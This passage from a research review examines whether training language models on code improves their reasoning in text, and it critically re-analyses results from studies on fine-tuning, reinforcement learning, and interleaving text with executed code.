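Much of the research on transfer is about a looser question, whether programming data of any kind makes a model better at reasoning in words. Studies from 2024 on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had mixed results. Lin and colleagues list Aryabumi and colleagues among those who found code generally helpful, and Petty and colleagues among those who found that it can hurt performance on natural-language tasks. In most later studies, researchers add code during fine-tuning, where they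 can control the data more closely.

In *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues sorted real chatbot conversations into programming and general ones, leaving out mathematics. They fine-tuned models from six families on sets of about 10,000 conversations that were all general, half general and half programming, or all programming. Across 12 reasoning tasks, models trained on the best set with code scored higher than those trained only on general conversations, by 1.5 points (Llama 3 8B) to 10.3 points (Mistral 7B).

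The average hides large differences between tasks, as these results for Llama 2 13B show.

| Task | General (%) | Half and half (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the first letters of words | 29.1 | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 7.7 | 14.3 | 27.8 |
| Following whether a coin is still heads up | 52.3 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| Reversing a list | 62.8 | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
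| SVAMP | 43.6 | 43.3 | 40.1 |

Training on programming conversations helped most with manipulating letters and tracking a state, which resemble what programs do, but it hurt performance on word problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word problems require a model to understand many kinds of intention, which it learns better from varied conversations. If so, the programming data improved something like execution but helped less with formulation than general conversations did.

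They also checked whether the gains came from writing code, by looking at the questions that a model got wrong after general training and right after programming training. Llama 1 13B answered 81.4% of these in plain text, and Llama 2 13B answered 90.7%, so the models weren't simply switching to programs. However, these percentages cover only the questions where programming data corrected the answer, not those where it made a right answer wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 2 13B must have lost more right answers than it gained, because its score fell by 6 points.

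### Which features of code matter

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared four versions of each model: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on 120,000 general examples in English, one on as many programming examples, and one on an even mixture of the two. A version fine-tuned on code was best on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding and on 64% of natural-language tasks. Since two of the four versions were fine-tuned on code, one of them would be best half the time if fine-tuning made no difference. The result is therefore strong for mathematics but modest for natural language.

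The English and programming examples also cover different questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' form. To isolate it, Waheed and colleagues kept the questions the same and rewrote the programming answers. They renamed the variables, scrambled the comments, removed the spacing, and had GPT-4o mini turn the code into pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

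Changing the code's structure hurt performance more than changing its names and comments, especially in mathematics. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, except on coding tasks, while the numbered steps in English generally did worst. Models could learn from code with nonsensical comments or an invented syntax almost as well as from the original. Java and Rust tended to help mathematics more than Python did, but the differences between languages were small.

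This suggests that a model benefits from seeing loops and conditions laid out explicitly, even if the code never runs. But it is weaker evidence against prose than it seems, because the English versions describe programs, with steps such as "Define a function named...", which isn't how people would explain a word problem.

Complexity is another candidate. In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted programming examples into five levels by cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) and, separately, by length. They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 8,087 examples from each level and on a mixture of all levels. Many of the models did best with code of medium complexity, much as Bi and colleagues had found, but Mistral 7B did best at the extremes.

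Their main result is that a single complexity level beat the mixture in 20 of 24 comparisons. But each comparison sets the best of five levels against one mixture. If complexity made no difference and the six scores varied at random, the mixture would come first one time in six, and a single level would win 20 of 24 comparisons on average, the same as the reported result. The case for choosing a particular complexity therefore has to rest on the shape of the curves.

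The comparison with text is also doubtful. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 60.2% after training on code of mixed complexity and 46.8% after training on ordinary chat. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 51.0% after the same code training and 52.8% after the same chat training. Since the smaller model outscored the larger one after chat training, the chat data probably damaged the larger model. If so, part of code's lead came from doing less harm. Twist and colleagues don't report scores for the models without fine-tuning, which would show how large that part is.

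On GSM8K, the text and code scores may not cover the same questions. Every score after training on code is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 questions, but the text scores include 81.9, 85.3 and 90.4, which aren't possible with 200 questions.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming

Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers and on programming problems, where software runs the model's program on test cases. Training on one often improves the other. In experiments from *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), each kind of training raised scores on both AIME and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The paper attributes this to better general reasoning, such as combining the results of earlier steps more accurately. It contrasts this with the explanation in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025)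 that many programming problems contain algebra or counting, so practice in mathematics helps with them directly.

Other experiments showed less transfer, or transfer in only one direction. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores. Training on code helped an instruction-tuned model on most other kinds of task, but not on Countdown. The effects on the base model were quite different. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science gained most from training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables gained little. It links this to how well pretraining covers each subject.

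Reward quality also affects transfer. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes this to a less reliable training signal for code, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests. That would produce one-way transfer even if both tasks used the same skill.

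These results mostly concern transfer between subjects, so they are limited evidence that text and code share a skill. A reasoning model typically writes a long chain of text before it writes a program, so reinforcement learning on programming problems also trains text reasoning. The interpreter checks only the final program, so the model gets no direct practice at producing the program's output. Any improvement on AIME probably comes from planning, checking work more carefully, or learning to reason for longer.

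*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics with an interpreter could use it well on other kinds of reasoning task. The models had the interpreter in both training and testing, so the result shows that the habit of using it carries over, but not how the models reason without it.

### Taking the interpreter away

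Training with an interpreter can make a model worse at reasoning in text. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a reasoning model was fine-tuned only on solutions that interleave text with executed code. Its accuracy without an interpreter then fell from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, and the share of answers it failed to finish rose from zero to 44%.

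The model kept working as though it still had an interpreter. It wrote programs, made up their output, revised the programs based on that output, and continued until it ran out of tokens. Its training had taught it to work in a way that depends on accurate results from outside the model.

Most of the loss seems to come from the unfinished answers. If they were all scored as wrong, the model got about 61% of its finished answers right (34.1 out of 56), compared with 54.3% before training. This comparison favors the trained model, because the problems it didn't finish were probably harder than average. But the model may still have been able to formulate problems as well as before, and have lost only the habit of carrying out its plans in words.

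When the training data also included text-only solutions, accuracy without an interpreter recovered to 49.0%, and the share of unfinished answers fell to 19%.

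## Training one model on both forms and interleaving them

One reason to teach a model both forms is that it may lose access to the interpreter. Another is that models seem to solve some problems only in text and others only with code. Developers can include complete solutions of both kinds in the training data, so that the model can answer any question in either form. Or they can train the model to alternate text and executed code within one solution.

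### Complete solutions of both kinds

In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) collected about 185,000 text solutions and 70,000 programs for many kinds of mathematics problem. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama, Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming, on both sets. The resulting models answer in text unless the prompt asks for a program. For their main results, they asked for a program and used a text answer only when the program didn't run. The table gives the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models over nine sets of problems.

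| Training data | Answers in text | Answers with programs | Program, or text if it doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text solutions only | 32.0 | | |
| Programs only | | 41.0 | |
| Both | 33.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The combined score of 47.9% is well above the score from either kind of data alone, but adding 70,000 programs to the training data raised the accuracy of text reasoning by only one point.

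Adding text solutions to the training data raised the accuracy of the model's programs by five points on average. Almost all of the gain came from the three multiple-choice sets, where accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points. On the other six sets the average change was 0.3 points. Yue and colleagues credit the text solutions with teaching the abstract reasoning that some multiple-choice questions need. But 90,000 of those solutions answer multiple-choice questions, so the model may just have learned to turn a result into one of the options.

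Falling back on text seems to add another 1.8 points, but this figure is doubtful. A program that doesn't run scores nothing, so replacing it with a text answer shouldn't lower the score. Yet the score fell by 7 points on a set of problems with simultaneous equations and by 2 points on another set. The two columns must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps because they come from separate runs, and that difference could be as large as the gain.

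In *Parrot*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated this training with their own solutions to problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and MathQA. Training on both forms raised Llama 2's average accuracy in text from 41.8% to 44.7%, while its accuracy with programs stayed at about 58%. Code Llama gained 3 points in text and none with programs. Training a model on both forms therefore lets it choose between them, but seems to improve each only a little.

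### How a model settles on one form

How the developer assigns the two forms to problems also matters. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, built two training sets for GSM8K, each half text and half code. In one set, each problem had solutions in only text or only code, while in the other, each had solutions in both. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set and sampled 64 solutions to every test question at several points during training.

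With one form per problem, pass@1 kept rising throughout training, but pass@k for large k rose at first and then fell sharply. With both forms per problem, pass@k stayed nearly stable, falling only slightly at large k. Both training sets had the same proportions of text and code, so the difference came from how the two forms were spread over the problems. Olmo 7B, a model from another family, showed the same pattern.

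Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to the model having to guess which form to use. Suppose the training data solves Olivia's bagel problem in code and Gretchen's coin problem in text. The form depends only on which collection each solution came from, not on the question. The model still has to predict how each solution begins, so it learns to rely on accidental features of the wording and becomes increasingly confident in them. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often the model answered each test question in code, and questions drifted towards being answered nearly always in code or nearly always in text. When the training data included both forms for each problem, the counts stayed balanced.

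This can lower pass@k without changing pass@1. For example, suppose a model can solve certain problems 20% of the time in code and never in text. If it uses each form half of the time, it solves such a problem in 10% of its attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 64. Now suppose it has settled on code for half of these problems and on text for the other half, and switches forms in only 1% of attempts. It still solves 10% on average at the first attempt, but only about 56% within 64 attempts, because it hardly ever tries code on the problems where it has settled on text.

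A synthetic task tests the explanation more cleanly. Each problem defines a series of variables, such as v = 3, o = v + 6 and b = v + 16, and asks for the value of one of them. Two chains of calculations start from the same variable, and only one leads to the target. A model working forwards has to pick a chain at its first step, but a model working backwards from the target doesn't. At large k, pass@k fell for models trained on forward solutions and stayed close to perfect for models trained on backward solutions.

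Backward solutions might just be easier, so Nguyen and colleagues also kept the forward order and added a sentence that shows which chain to follow by listing the variables the target depends on. After 16 passes through this data, the smallest model was right 93% of the time with one attempt and 100% with 32. Without such a sentence, shuffling the definitions could change which chain a model picked.

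The analogy with text and code is imperfect because only one chain can be right, while text and code can both solve the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues also did not train a model on text alone or code alone, so their experiment compares two ways of mixing but does not test whether either beats a single form.

They also tried to recover the lost variety without retraining, by forcing each solution to begin with one of the eight most likely first tokens. They tested this on models trained on a different set of math solutions and compared it with making the choice of tokens more random. After one pass through the data, forcing the first token gave the smallest model a pass@8 of 73%, compared with 62% for extra randomness. After eight passes, when the loss of variety had set in, the scores were 73% and 72%. So the method was little better than extra randomness at the point where a developer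 would need it.

### Writing one form from the other

A model can also write both text and code for the same problem and use one as a draft for the other. Jin and colleagues first studied the errors in each form. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama on MathQA, read 50 wrong solutions in each form to find categories of error, and had GPT-4 sort all the errors into those categories. About half of the errors in text were calculation errors, and the next most common were steps that contradicted each other. In programs, wrong reasoning was the main problem, and about a quarter of the errors came from badly defined variables.

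Programs misread the question less often than text did, which Jin and colleagues attribute to defining variables. Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse with ChatGPT. The error categories overlap, since a model that misreads a question will often define the wrong variables. These counts therefore depend a good deal on how researchers classify such cases.

Parrot, the training method that Jin and colleagues built on this analysis, has three subtasks.

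1. List the key facts in the question. For Olivia, these are 23 dollars, five bagels and 3 dollars each.
2. Write a program from them, which Python runs.
3. Rewrite the program as a text solution, using the values that Python calculated along the way, such as 15 dollars spent and 8 left.

The model trains on all the subtasks at once. Listing the facts helped little on easier problems, so Jin and colleagues used it only for MathQA. This table shows average accuracy on the three problem sets after fine-tuning.

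| Model | Text, ordinary training | Text, Parrot | Programs, ordinary training | Programs, Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Code Llama 7B | 41.3 | 58.2 | 62.5 | 64.3 |

The large gain in text comes mostly from the interpreter. On GSM8K, Llama 2 scored 44.1% with ordinary text reasoning and 49.4% when it wrote its text from a program without seeing the program's results. With the results, it scored 60.8%, about the same as the program itself (59.7%). On SVAMP, where the text solutions did not include these results, text scored 12 points lower than programs. A Parrot text solution is closer to an explanation of a finished calculation than to reasoning in text.

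Jin and colleagues also tested text reasoning on its own, training new models on the correct text solutions that the method had produced. These models did better than models trained on the original text solutions, even with equal amounts of data. Programs may therefore help produce good training data, even for a model that will later reason without an interpreter.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Humans Write Code?*, reversed the order. They found that models often solve everyday verbal problems correctly in text but get them wrong in a program, which they called code translation errors. Their method, Human-Think Language, has the model write a complete text solution, calculations included, and then a program that follows it. If the model forgets to borrow when subtracting from Olivia's 4718203 dollars in the text and gets 4718198, the program can still subtract correctly.

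A model can write a sound text solution and then ignore it when it writes the program. Li and colleagues discouraged this by hiding nearly all of the question while the model wrote its program during part of the training, so it had to work from its own text. They then used reinforcement learning that gave full reward when both answers were right, 0.6 when only the program was right and 0.3 when only the text was. The next table shows results for a version of MAmmoTH based on Code Llama 7B, with scores averaged over eight problem sets.

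| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 39.3 |
| Program alone | 59.8 |
| Program alone, after extra training on programs | 60.3 |
| Program, or text if it doesn't run | 62.2 |
| Full text solution, then program | 63.0 |
| The same, with the question hidden in training | 66.0 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 66.3 |

Only 39% of the model's text solutions were right, but 63% of the programs it wrote after them were. Either many of the wrong solutions contained a usable plan, or the programs ignored the text and worked from the question. The second is possible because the model could see the question again during testing and solved 60% of the problems with a program alone. The 3-point gain from writing the text first and the further 3 points from hiding the question are better measures of what the text contributed. The gain was largest on NumGLUE, which has many questions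 about everyday situations, where accuracy rose from 56.6% to 75.1%.

### Alternating text and code

In all of these methods, the model writes a program once and Python calculates its result. *ToRA* (2023) describes an early system that interleaves text and code. The model switches from text to a program for steps that suit code, such as solving an equation, and it learned to do so by imitating recorded solutions.

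Interleaving doesn't guarantee that the code is useful. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, point out that a model may finish a problem in words and run code only to confirm the answer. It may also make a mistake while reasoning in words and copy the wrong number into its program, where the interpreter can't detect the error. Or it may describe an algorithm step by step in text and then write the same algorithm in Python.

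The ThinC method lets a model write one short plan in text and then only code blocks, each of which can build on the output of earlier ones. A larger model wrote solutions in this format, and the researchers kept 12,200 that were correct, ran without errors, had at least three code blocks and spent less than half their length on the plan. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on these solutions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. This table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with at most 32,000 tokens per attempt.

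| Model | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Text | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to use Python | Interleaved | 62.6 |
| ASTER 4B | Interleaved, with further training | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | Text | 75.2 |
| ThinC 4B | Short plan, then code | 78.1 |

The comparison with ASTER is the most informative, because both systems start from the same Qwen3 4B model and use similar reinforcement learning. ThinC led by about 4 points, with fewer code blocks per solution (6.1 compared with 11.1) and slightly shorter solutions. The uncertainty on each score is more than 4 points either way, so the lead may be partly chance. The 13-point lead over plain Qwen3 reasoning in text is harder to interpret, since that model did not get the same further training. Format alone did not produce that lead, because ThinC scored only 48.1% after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

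Hwang and colleagues argue that ThinC reasons in code because its final answer appeared in the interpreter's output in 99.2% of solutions, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, an interleaved system. But a model that worked out its answer in words and then ran code to confirm it would produce the same pattern. The larger model was also instructed to explain its reasoning in code comments, so some of the text reasoning has moved there.

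A problem from AIME 2026 shows what the method does well. The task is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. ThinC's plan rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Its first program tries pairs of numbers and prints 70, and four more programs confirm this by counting in other ways. The search is as conclusive as an argument by hand, but it doesn't explain why the answer is 70. A person might instead notice that adding 1 to any such number must give a product of two different whole numbers greater than 1, which rules out primes and squares of primes. Of the 100 numbers from 2 to 101, 26 are prime and 4 are squares of primes, which leaves 70.

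ThinC can't write text between programs, but it often recovers when a program fails. Hwang and colleagues looked at solutions in which the first few code blocks all raised errors. ThinC still reached the right answer in 64–69% of cases after one, two or three failures, and in 33.3% after five. ASTER's rate fell from 52.1% after one failure to 18.5% after five. The systems failed on different problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model can respond to an error message without discussing it in words.

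### Habits of models that use an interpreter well

To find the habits that make interleaved reasoning work, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on puzzles and mathematics. The strongest, Qwen3 8B, solved 66.5% of the problems, and the others solved 36.2% and 10.3%. In at least 96% of its solutions, Qwen3 checked its results, broke the problem into parts and worked backwards from the goal. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44% of solutions, compared with 9% and 7% for the other models.

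The three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the habits cause the success. To test whether they do, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the training solutions to display the habits, then trained models with and without the rewriting, following ReTool's method. They measured scores after reinforcement learning and averaged them over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems.

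| Model | Ordinary solutions | Solutions with added habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

The habits helped the two weaker models but lowered the strongest one's score by more than 8 points. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest that the rewritten solutions taught Qwen3 to answer more briefly and to use words such as "wait" and "check" less often. When they trained a version of Qwen3 that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, the habits improved the fine-tuned model. Teaching these habits therefore seems useful mainly when a model doesn't already have them.

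These habits use code to test a plan rather than to do a subtraction. A check can show that the formulation is wrong, as CodeAdapt's checks did.

### Mixing compared with more attempts at one form

Zhao and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of combining text and code came from having two attempts. None of the training studies here repeated their control. Yue and colleagues could have tried a second program, as a comparison, whenever the first didn't run. Parrot needs a program, a run and then a rewrite to produce a text solution, and a vote over several ordinary text solutions might have recovered part of the same gain. Li and colleagues compared Human-Think Language, which also writes two solutions, with writing one. Extra length probably doesn't explain ThinC's lead over ASTER, because ThinC's solutions were shorter.

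The evidence that mixing text and code can work better than repeating one form comes from two other results. With ChatGPT, voting over both forms did slightly better than voting over text alone. Lin and Xu's interleaved model kept a larger lead over text at 256 attempts, though that comparison was less evenly matched.

### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Accuracy measures only final answers, so it can hide a drawback of giving models a code interpreter. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without an interpreter on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because a language model had judged that Python would help but would not be enough on its own. Considering only problems with correct answers, GPT-5 then compared each model's two solutions and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors. Megagon Labs, the researchers' employer,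 reports that ACL 2026, a language technology conference, accepted the paper.

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Judge preferred the solution with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
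| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

The study's summary reports that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points and that the judge preferred solutions without tools up to 41.5% more often, but these figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, and the judge preferred that model's solutions with tools only slightly. The 41.5% is for GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy fell when it had tools. It is a relative difference, since the judge preferred solutions without tools 58.6% of the time and solutions with tools 41.4% of the time. The judge preferred solutions with tools only for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most accuracy from tools.

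On average, the judge preferred the solutions without tools in 52.4% of comparisons, a small margin from a single judge that was also one of the models in the test. Other measures also favored the solutions without tools. Solutions with tools left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% compared with 46.2%), although this measure also penalizes valid solutions that take a different route. With tools, arithmetic errors were rarer, but errors of logic and unjustified assumptions were more common.

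Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying problem tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In one of their examples, a model looks for the minimum of an expression by testing values numerically. It gets the right answer, but testing some of infinitely many values only supports that answer and doesn't prove that no smaller value exists. ThinC's search for numbers of the form a + b + ab doesn't have this flaw, because it covers every pair that could matter.

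The researchers also read the 70 solutions that their measures marked as most suspicious and found the problem in 54.3% of them. The measures can therefore find real cases, but this percentage is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall, because the researchers chose these solutions for being suspicious.

They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a prompt instruction to use code only for hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to ordinary tool solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without tools. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same answer, which taught the model to favor the one with fuller reasoning. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy held at 27.6%.
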